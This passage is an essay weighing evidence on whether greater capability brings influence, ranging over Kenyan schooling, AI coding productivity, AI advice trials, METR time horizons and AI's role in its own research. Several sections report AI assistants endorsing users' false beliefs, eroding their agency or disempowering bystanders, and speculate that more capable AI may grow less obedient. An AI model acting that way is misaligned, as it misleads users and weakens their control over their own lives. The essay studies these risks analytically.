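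Chief executives are also well above average. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, compared Swedish men's cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height at 18. Of the three, noncognitive ability, which covers personality traits such as self-confidence, most distinguished chief executives from other skilled professionals. On the three traits combined, the median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population. An earlier version of the study, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014), put the same executives in the top 0.2% for pay and found that the traits accounted for less than a quarter of their extra pay.

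Suppose a country has a million men, 200 of whom run large companies, and half of those 200 come from the top 5% in these traits. Then 1 in 500 of the men in the top 5% runs a large company, compared with 1 in 9,500 of the rest. A man in the top group is 19 times as likely to have such a job, but 499 out of 500 men in that group don't have one.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. They are clearly right that the traits are not sufficient, but "necessary" seems too strong, because nearly half of the executives could fall outside the top 5% even when the median is inside it. Height is also an odd thing to count as a capability. If tall men do better because boards think they look like leaders, that part of their success doesn't come from being good at the job.

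Powerful people are therefore more able than average, though many people without power are just as able. Ability makes people much more likely to hold office, which gives some support to the view that capability is the main source of influence. But only a few able people can hold office, and none of these studies shows that ability decides which of them do.

### A scholarship in Kenya

People who score well at 18 may differ from others in ways that surveys don't record. An experiment avoids this problem by determining at random who learns more. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) followed up one such experiment in Busia, a poor rural district of western Kenya. In 2001 a Dutch non-profit set up a scholarship competition for girls in 34 randomly chosen primary schools, with 35 other schools for comparison. Sixth-year girls who scored in the top 15% on the government's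 exam won about $38 over two years, at a time when the average annual income in Kenya was about $400.

Four to five years later, the researchers surveyed 1,387 of the girls, then aged 17 to 21. Those from the scholarship schools scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher across five tests, and about 39% of them had attended some secondary school, compared with 30% of the others.

The young women from the scholarship schools were also about a quarter less likely to agree that men may beat wives and children who misbehave. Parents had helped to choose the husbands of 1.8% of them, compared with 4.2% of the young women from the comparison schools. The proportion who had married a man of their own choosing stayed the same, so the programme seems to have shifted some power from parents to daughters. The numbers are small, though. In a group of 700 young women, there would be about 13 arranged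 marriages instead of 29, a difference only just larger than chance might produce.

The political results were different. The young women from the scholarship schools knew more about politics, read newspapers more often and were less satisfied with the government. But they were no more likely to think that someone like them could change anything, to join community groups or to say that they would vote. The share who said they would vote was an estimated 2.6 percentage points lower, but the margin of error included a rise of 6 points. There was also some evidence that they had become more willing to accept political violence. About 29% agreed that it is sometimes necessary in a just cause, compared with 23% of those from the other schools.

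The prize money and the honour of winning can't explain these results. Nearly all of the girls had only an 8% chance of a scholarship, based on their earlier test scores, and the main effects appeared among them too. They seem to have learned more because pupils and teachers in their schools worked harder. But this doesn't prove that skill was responsible, because secondary school also gave some of them new contacts and perhaps more confidence. The experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effects of what they learned in class.

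Friedman and colleagues think the girls had little scope to change Kenyan politics, which a few leaders ran through backroom deals. A daughter can refuse a proposed husband at home, but knowing the health minister's name gives her no way to reach him. They suggest that the same schooling might lead to more civic involvement in a country where ordinary people have more say. If so, the experiment fits the view that capability matters in combination with other factors.

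### Does schooling make people vote?

Education is the best single predictor of whether someone votes. Willeck and Mendelberg call the link one of the most replicated findings in political science. But for much of the last century, Americans became steadily better educated while turnout fell. Education may still increase voting, since something else may have pushed turnout down, but the decline has led researchers to look for cases where people got more schooling for reasons unrelated to their interest in politics.

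Laws that raise the school-leaving age keep some teenagers in school who would otherwise have left. In *Does Education Improve Citizenship?* (2003), Milligan and colleagues used such laws, along with limits on child labour, and found that extra schooling raised turnout in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. When they accounted for who was registered to vote, the American results moved closer to the British ones. They suggest that American registration rules may have kept less educated people from voting. On this reading, schooling helped people register, and it made little difference to turnout where registering was easier.

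Marshall (2019) also used American leaving-age laws and found no clear effect. Willeck and Mendelberg reran his analysis and estimated that turnout rises by 4 percentage points for each extra year of school. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 11, so the estimate is too imprecise to show an effect or to rule out a large one.

Studies of college disagree as well. Berinsky and Lenz (2011) used the Vietnam War draft, which led many young American men to get more education than they otherwise would have. They found little reliable evidence that the extra education increased political participation. Dee (2003) compared people who grew up at different distances from a community college and found that education raised voter turnout. The two studies may both be right, because men who enrolled to avoid the war were very different from people who enrolled because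 they lived near a college.

The strongest evidence of an effect comes from experiments with younger children. Sondheimer and Green (2010) examined the Perry Preschool programme, which gave children tutoring and mentoring, and a trial that placed some pupils in smaller classes. In both cases, children who got the extra help were more likely to finish high school and later to vote, according to official records. Like the Kenyan experiment, these results show that better schooling changed behaviour, but not which part of the schooling was responsible.

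The number of civics lessons pupils take has hardly any relation to whether they vote later. Lessons with open debate or practical community work look more promising, especially for pupils from marginalised groups, though Willeck and Mendelberg say that rigorous tests are scarce. If the difference is real, practice in taking part may matter more than knowing how parliament works.

Turnout is weak evidence about influence. Voting uses a small power that every adult citizen already has, and a single vote almost never changes the result. Even if schooling doesn't raise turnout, it may still help people win an argument with a landlord or run a union.

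### When everyone gets more schooling

A *positional good* is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it other people have. Norman Nie, Jane Junn and Kenneth Stehlik-Barry argued in 1996 that education is a positional good in politics. Schooling sorts people into higher and lower social positions, and those in higher positions are closer to politicians and journalists. In their account, this access makes people take part in politics.

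Suppose a minister has time for twenty visitors a week and always sees the twenty best-educated people who ask. If everyone gets three more years of school, the same twenty people get in. But if everyone except one regular visitor gets them, she may lose her place, even though she knows as much as she did before. This would explain why American turnout didn't rise with education, because the number of places near the top didn't grow.

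Finnish conscripts' test scores rose without making more room among the top 1% of earners, which could still include only one man in a hundred. Terviö reports that the average score on the army's nine-point scale was 5.05 for men born in 1962 and had reached 5.87 by the time the army apparently adjusted the scale in 1996, a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations.

Campbell tested the positional account in 2009 and found that it holds only for political activities that depend on knowing people, such as persuading others to support a candidate or raising money for a campaign. It doesn't hold for voting, which people can do without contacts, so it seems to explain competition for attention but not politics as a whole.

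It also leaves out most of what people do with their education. A fisherman who learns to read a tide table can get home safely, and he loses nothing if his neighbours learn to read one too. People may even gain more when others learn as well, since a village where everyone can read a contract is harder to cheat than one where a single person can. Strenze argues that a society which matches able people to suitable positions should also grow faster, which would benefit some of those who lose the competition for the best jobs.

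The two kinds of gain aren't always easy to separate. When a Kenyan daughter gains the power to choose her husband, her parents lose some of their power over her, so her gain depends partly on her position relative to them. But it doesn't depend on other girls staying less educated. If every daughter in Busia learned more, all of them could become freer to choose, whereas the number of seats in parliament would stay the same.

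### Educating a person and training an AI

Training an AI system resembles schooling in that it improves what the system can do but doesn't by itself provide a budget or a position of authority. The results from Kenya and from American voter registration suggest that the effects of such an improvement depend on what the learner's situation allows, and there is no obvious reason why this should be less true of a machine.

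Studies of people are a poor guide to the size of the effect, though, because human ability varies only within a limited range. Suppose a researcher studies burglars who know either one or two of the six digits that open a safe. She would hardly ever see one succeed and might conclude that knowledge has little to do with opening safes, but she would be badly wrong about a burglar who knew all six digits. Similarly, a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and income describes the range of ability found among people, so we can't infer from it how much a system far outside that range could gain.

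AI models also differ from people in that their skills can be copied. The Kenyan schools had to teach every girl, then start again with the next year's girls, whereas a developer trains a model once and every copy has the skill from the first day. But copying helps little with positional goods, because a thousand equally good copies seeking a meeting with the minister would still be competing for twenty places.

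Credentials and contacts also work differently for AI systems. An AI system can pass a bar exam but can't be admitted to the bar, and it lacks the rights that the young women in Busia had as citizens, such as the right to vote at 18. Test scores can still serve as something like a credential. Companies often choose between systems by comparing their scores on standard tests, so a high score may bring a system more work and more access whether or not the test measures what the company needs. Strenze had much the same worry about intelligence tests.

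A person who does well early in her career keeps the contacts she makes for years, and her first promotion makes the next one easier. When a company replaces one AI model with a better one, the customers and contracts normally stay with the company. Much of the advantage that a person builds up over a career would therefore go to an AI system's owner instead of the system.

Education may also affect whose ends people use their skills to serve. In Busia, girls who learned more at school became less willing to defer to authority, even though their teachers beat pupils, taught by rote and didn't tolerate challenges. This is evidence against the view of some social theorists that schools mainly train people to obey. One might expect an AI system to become less obedient too as it learns more, however hard its developers train it to follow instructions.

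The Kenyan result only weakly supports that. The girls already had interests of their own, including whom they would marry and whether their husbands could beat them, and schooling seems to have made them readier to defend those interests. Developers train AI systems largely towards ends that other people have chosen, and it isn't clear that a system has any prior interests that its new skills could serve. A better-trained system might just serve its user better, like the driverless taxi.

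In the Kenyan data, however, a simple comparison of more and less educated girls misses most of education's effect on their satisfaction with authority. It suggests that a rise of one standard deviation in test scores lowers satisfaction by about 0.2 standard deviations, while the estimate based on the experiment is more than 1.1. Friedman and colleagues think this is because pupils who dislike authority tend to leave strict schools early, so the ones who stay longest were more obedient to begin with. Similarly, if a developer's most capable models all follow instructions well, that could be because it discarded the ones that didn't.

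## What AI assistance and cognitive enhancement do for people's influence

Schooling and AI assistance are both forms of *uplift*, an increase in what an agent can do that comes from outside it. Schooling takes years and people keep much of what they learn, while an AI assistant can improve someone's work within minutes but helps only as long as they have access to it. A clerk at the port who asks an assistant to explain the tide tables may notice, without taking a class, that the channel is silting up. If she writes a warning, whether it gives her more influence depends on what others do with it.

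### From code to users

Software development is a good place to study this because developers leave a record of each step. A developer saves her code in small bundles called *commits*, then opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review her changes and merge them into the shared program. Later, the team packages the program as a *release* that people can install.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

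AI probably caused only part of that increase. The main estimate is that it raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods may understate an effect that grows as people get used to the tools. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

The extra pull requests don't seem to be padding, because they were larger than before, and developers who wanted to inflate the count would have split their work into smaller ones. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues point out that none of their checks measures what the added code was worth.

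Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number with no human reviewer grew about ninefold. Software did more of the reviewing, and human reviewers more often approved code without comment. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring about quality.

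Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers from the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out a task alone.

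| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the gain disappears because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. The researchers estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. A value of 0 would mean that extra code could not make up for missing human work at all, and higher values mean it can do so more easily.

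Suppose that a release needs code and human checking, that both matter equally, and that each starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output is

(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × checking⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output from 1 to only 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise it to 1.26, because the number of people checking the code would stay the same. Doubling both the code and the checking would double the output. Jones's model of research has the same structure, with slow tasks holding up fast ones.

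A new app still has no effect until someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues studied four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. MIT Sloan reports the same pattern, with more app releases but no rise in downloads or user reviews. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have made more difference.

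Something similar seems to happen when people start businesses. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that AI has helped more people start ventures, especially alone, but the number of high-quality ventures hasn't risen in proportion. A founder can now build an app without hiring a programmer, but she still has to find customers, and she has more rivals.

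### Who gains from AI advice

Small business owners can act on advice without anyone's approval, so they should find it easier than most people to turn help into results. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an early test of this in Kenya. From May to November 2023, half of 640 owners could ask a GPT-4-based adviser questions through WhatsApp, while the other half received a training guide. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenues or profits. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

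The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed, according to the researchers' account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions such as cutting prices and buying advertisements, which raised their costs or reduced their margins. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, one car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

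The trial used a model that is now old, and 80% of the owners had never tried such a tool. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a more recent experiment, which tested the effect of knowing how to use AI rather than having access to it. Some of the 515 fast-growing startups in the experiment received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The startups that received it found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others. The gains were largest among the most successful tenth, so a typical firm may have gained much less.

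In other trials, the weakest people gained most. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. The participants had to work out the cause from several documents and write a reply. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated ones. With AI, both groups did better and the gap shrank to 0.14.

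The participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they seem to have kept a little of their gain. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they worked hard. Only those who also worked hard did much better on the later questions, though such people might have done better anyway.

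The trials in Kenya and Argentina probably had different results because the assistant left different work for the person to do. It could write most of a good email, but it couldn't run a car wash, so the result there still depended on the owner's judgement. Cruces and colleagues review earlier trials that fit this explanation. In one, an assistant that suggested replies to 5,172 customer-support workers raised the output of novices by about a third and hardly helped the most experienced. But a study of more than 160,000 software developers found gains mainly among the experienced, and He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority. So a person's skill alone doesn't predict how much AI will help.

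Two studies should provide more evidence. Researchers in Tanzania are testing voice-based training and generative AI for self-employed people until the end of 2026, and *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala.

### Novices in a laboratory

Some work also requires practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

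Few people in either group succeeded, so the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to how much newer ones would help. It does show that a model can score high on written biology tests without making a novice who consults it much more capable in the lab.

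### Help that narrows a person's choices

These trials test whether assistance helps people achieve more. Some researchers worry that it could do so while leaving people with less control over their lives. AI safety researchers often aim for systems that do what their users intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this is not enough, because a system can also change what its users intend. If developers train a system to satisfy people, it may learn that people with simpler and more predictable wishes are easier to satisfy.

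Suppose the pianist asks an assistant every week what to play next. It suggests pieces she is likely to enjoy, mostly ones she can learn quickly. After five years she has enjoyed every suggestion, but she no longer wants to play anything difficult, and her technique has declined so much that she couldn't. Her effective agency looks excellent because she has achieved all her aims, but her empowerment, which counts the outcomes within her reach, would be lower than when she started.

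She might not notice the loss. Mitelut and colleagues draw on a theory in neuroscience that people feel in control of an action when its result matches what they expected. The pianist chooses a piece and then hears herself play it, so she feels in control. She could feel this way wherever her wish to play the piece came from. In simple simulations, Mitelut and colleagues also found that a system could greatly change people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

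They go further and claim that systems aligned to intent will necessarily converge on reducing human agency, which seems too strong. A system that answers one question and never learns what happened to its user has nothing to gain by changing what the user wants. The argument applies better to a system that developers train on people's reactions over months, as some social media companies do to keep people scrolling. Friends and teachers also change what people want, often for the better, so a change of intention isn't in itself a loss.

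They propose training AI systems to preserve people's agency as a separate goal, and having the systems estimate how each action would affect that agency. This might protect the pianist's options, but it would leave the AI to judge which options matter to her. It may also conflict with how developers train assistants today. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well assistants support their users' agency, suggests a tension between supporting agency and following instructions. For example, an assistant that keeps proposing hard pieces when the pianist asks only for easy ones is disobeying her.

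An assistant can serve its user well while taking options away from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helps one user in a small grid world shared with a bystander. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost power in between 27% and 96% of the worlds they generated. Similarly, an assistant that booked every free berth in a harbour in case its user, a shipowner, needed one would leave none for her competitors.

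### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost agency in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. By this definition, someone isn't disempowered just because she has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars.

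A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest from none to severe for three kinds of potential:

- **reality distortion**, as when the assistant confirms a user's belief that government agents are following him;
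- **value judgement distortion**, as when a user relies on the assistant to tell her whether she is a good person;
- **action distortion**, as when the assistant writes every message in a courtship and the user sends them word for word.

On a test set, the stronger model's grade was within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software development.

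They also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user seemed to have taken on a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory the assistant had endorsed. In about 1 in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages the assistant had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

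Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse, roughly as Mitelut and colleagues describe. These conversations also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because the mix of users giving ratings changed.

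Most of the researchers' evidence comes from single conversations with one company's product, and two of the four authors work for that company. This evidence can't show whether a person who asks for help every day gradually stops deciding things for herself. It also measures something other than influence. For example, a man who gets a date by sending love letters he didn't write has changed an outcome, though perhaps not in a way he would endorse.

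### When nobody needs the dockers

People could also lose influence without becoming less skilled or being misled. If every docker at a port goes on strike, the port stops. Once machines can unload the ships, cargo will keep moving during a strike. The dockers are as skilled as before, but they have less power because it depended on other people needing their work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this could happen to humanity as a whole. People influence economies and governments deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also because economies and governments can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and workers spend much of it on things they want, so companies make those things. A government that depends on taxes on wages has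 a reason to keep people healthy and educated.

If AI does most of the work, these reasons weaken. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose to companies that don't, and a government that taxes AI profits would depend less on its citizens. These changes could reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich on AI can lobby against laws to protect human jobs. All of this could happen even if no AI system seeks power or deceives anyone.

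Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between *relative* and *absolute* disempowerment. If an economy grew tenfold while the share that people control fell from 90% to 30%, the disempowerment would be relative. People would have more than three times as much wealth as before but would no longer make most decisions about resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

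The argument is strongest where human influence depends on labour and weaker where it rests on law, because people who do no work can still own shares and vote. Politicians court pensioners, for example, even though pensioners have little power to strike. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those laws have lasted partly because states needed their people, but this is hard to check because nobody has seen a state that doesn't need them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

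In the software studies, people are still the bottleneck between writing code and releasing it. This gives reviewers some leverage, since little useful software is released without them, but it also gives companies a reason to remove the bottleneck. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review became more common than human review within months of the order to double output. Individual developers had become more productive, but the company relied less on their judgement of one another's work.

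### Enhancing brains

Cognitive enhancement changes the person instead of giving her a helper. Existing drugs such as modafinil seem to help healthy people only modestly, if at all. Much larger improvements in memory or reasoning, through methods such as brain implants or genetic changes, are still speculative.

As with schooling, some of the gains would be positional. A drug that helps pianists memorise music would not create more places at a conservatoire, however many applicants took it. Their audiences might hear better concerts, though. Patients would be better off if every surgeon became less likely to make mistakes, and an enhancement that helps a researcher find a vaccine benefits people who don't compete with her.

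The same enhancement can give someone an advantage over rivals and also have benefits that remain when everyone has it. A lawyer with a perfect memory wins more cases against ordinary lawyers, but she loses that advantage if her opponents also have perfect memories. Their clients may still benefit, because both sides will overlook fewer facts. Enhancing persuasiveness would probably be more positional than enhancing memory, since much persuasion aims to get people to choose one side over another.

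An enhanced person might keep her gains more securely than someone who uses an assistant, because no company can take away her improved memory. An implant that needs maintenance is less secure. Around 2020, the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retinas, and people who had them could no longer rely on getting repairs. The maker of a memory implant would have power over part of its customers' ability to think.

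### Cleverer animals

Some writers have proposed raising the cognitive capacities of other animals, such as chimpanzees or dolphins. The science-fiction novelist David Brin popularised the word "uplift" for this. In his novels, an uplifted species owes its patrons up to 100,000 years of service, so it gains some influence through greater capability but is also bound to serve others. In 2008, the futurist George Dvorsky considered whether people are morally obliged to enhance animals and bring them into human society. Bringing animals into human society might increase their influence more than enhancing them would.

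A clever animal can affect some outcomes without having legal standing. In 1968, an orangutan called Fu Manchu repeatedly got out of his enclosure at a zoo in Omaha by opening a door with a piece of wire, which he hid in his mouth between escapes. Until his keepers found the wire, his skill gave him some brute power, in Lukes and Haglund's sense. It let him leave his enclosure for a while, though he still couldn't affect whether he lived in a zoo.

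Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, touched a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which many researchers take as a sign of self-awareness. In 2022, New York's highest court ruled 5–2 that she could not use habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners challenge their detention. The majority held that the right belongs to human beings. It did not dispute that elephants are intelligent, so greater intelligence would presumably not have changed the outcome.

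The two dissenting judges did give weight to what elephants can do, which suggests another way capability can matter. An animal that could explain in court what it wanted would be much harder to ignore. It could find allies, who might get the law changed. But at least at first, it would need people to listen and act for it, and they could stop whenever they chose.

An uplifted animal might end up with less effective agency. A chimpanzee who wants fruit and company can often get both in a good zoo. If enhancement also led her to want to choose where she lives and what happens to her children, she would have new aims that she had no power to achieve. But a wild crow that became better at finding food would benefit at once, because it can forage without anyone's permission.

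## What growing capability has brought AI systems in influence

AI systems have become far more capable since 2023. But unlike the crow, they do most of their work with tools and access that people have given them, so their influence need not have grown at the same rate.

### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of AI capability is the *time horizon*, which the non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

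The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but not on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of a model doesn't lengthen its horizon, because 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

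GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In spring 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least 270 times GPT-4's horizon, or eight doublings in three years. In its original paper, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while METR (2026) estimated a doubling every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had made some recent horizons up to 20% too long.

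The latest values are very uncertain. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left METR with few tasks that could show the limit of its ability. METR's margin of error for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). These added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found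 none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### From tests to real work

METR's tests measure capability almost exactly as defined at the start, because the testers supply the access and tools. They also leave out much of what influence depends on. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, no task involves working with or against anyone else, few require the agent to conserve a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

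In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

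Part of that gap arises because METR measures task length by how long people new to a project take, and someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer 160 minutes might take an OpenAI researcher 16, so it would count as a much shorter task at OpenAI even if the AI did equally well on it. That still leaves a gap of three or four times, which messier work could plausibly explain. Naam's adjustments are his own, but the direction of the result agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

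### How many firms use AI, and what it changes for them

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited in August 2026. The share depends heavily on what firms are asked. The bureau had earlier asked them whether they used AI "in producing goods and services". Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from those answers that about 11% of Americans, weighted by employment, were using AI at work in late 2025, down a percentage point.

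Other surveys give far higher figures. In The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of 2,473 small-business owners said they used AI, up from 56% two years earlier. Only 18% of those users, or about 15% of the owners surveyed, had fully integrated it into their main operations. The owners had all attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may be keener on new methods than most small-business owners.

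A firm can use AI without being changed by it. In early 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to productivity over the previous three years. On average, they estimated a gain of 0.29% in sales per employee. These are managers' impressions and predate the models of 2026, but they concern AI's effect on firms rather than just its use.

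### AI's part in building AI

AI seems to have had a much larger effect on its own development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. OpenAI's figures from the same month suggest a similar dependence on people, since humans had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

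The share of work done by AI is a poor measure of how much difference the AI made, since people might have done the same work almost as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring that difference. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found that its models' scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

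If both figures are right, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9. That is a large influence on one company's research, but far smaller than employees believed. In informal polls, those using the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and pointed out that a gain in one person's productivity doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that AI increased the code developers wrote more than the software they released.

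There are also reasons to doubt the 1.9 figure. Anthropic's index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but spending also pays for staff and experiments. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations with much confidence because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help its competitors.

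Even on METR's reading, most of the influence belongs to people rather than to the AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that human researchers remain in control and use the models largely as assistants. The researchers choose what to build, so they and their employer gain most of the added power to achieve aims. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

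### Why nobody can divide one series by another

Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in the spring, the best measured horizon roughly tripled, from about 5 hours to at least 16. Over a slightly longer period, the share of American firms using AI grew by about a fifth. These two figures can't be combined into a meaningful estimate of how much influence grows when capability triples.

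However capable AI becomes, the share of firms can grow from 22% to at most 100%, about 4.5 times its present size, whereas a horizon can keep doubling. The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. Naam gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80% reliability, a quarter of its horizon at 50%. Neither number measures how much more capable the model is in general, since a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard.

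The two series also measure different things. The horizon is for the best model METR has tested, whereas a firm counts as using AI even if its staff only write emails with a much older one. That firm counts the same as one that lets an agent place its orders. Firms also take time to change how they work, so the adoption figures for July may partly reflect models from a year or two before.

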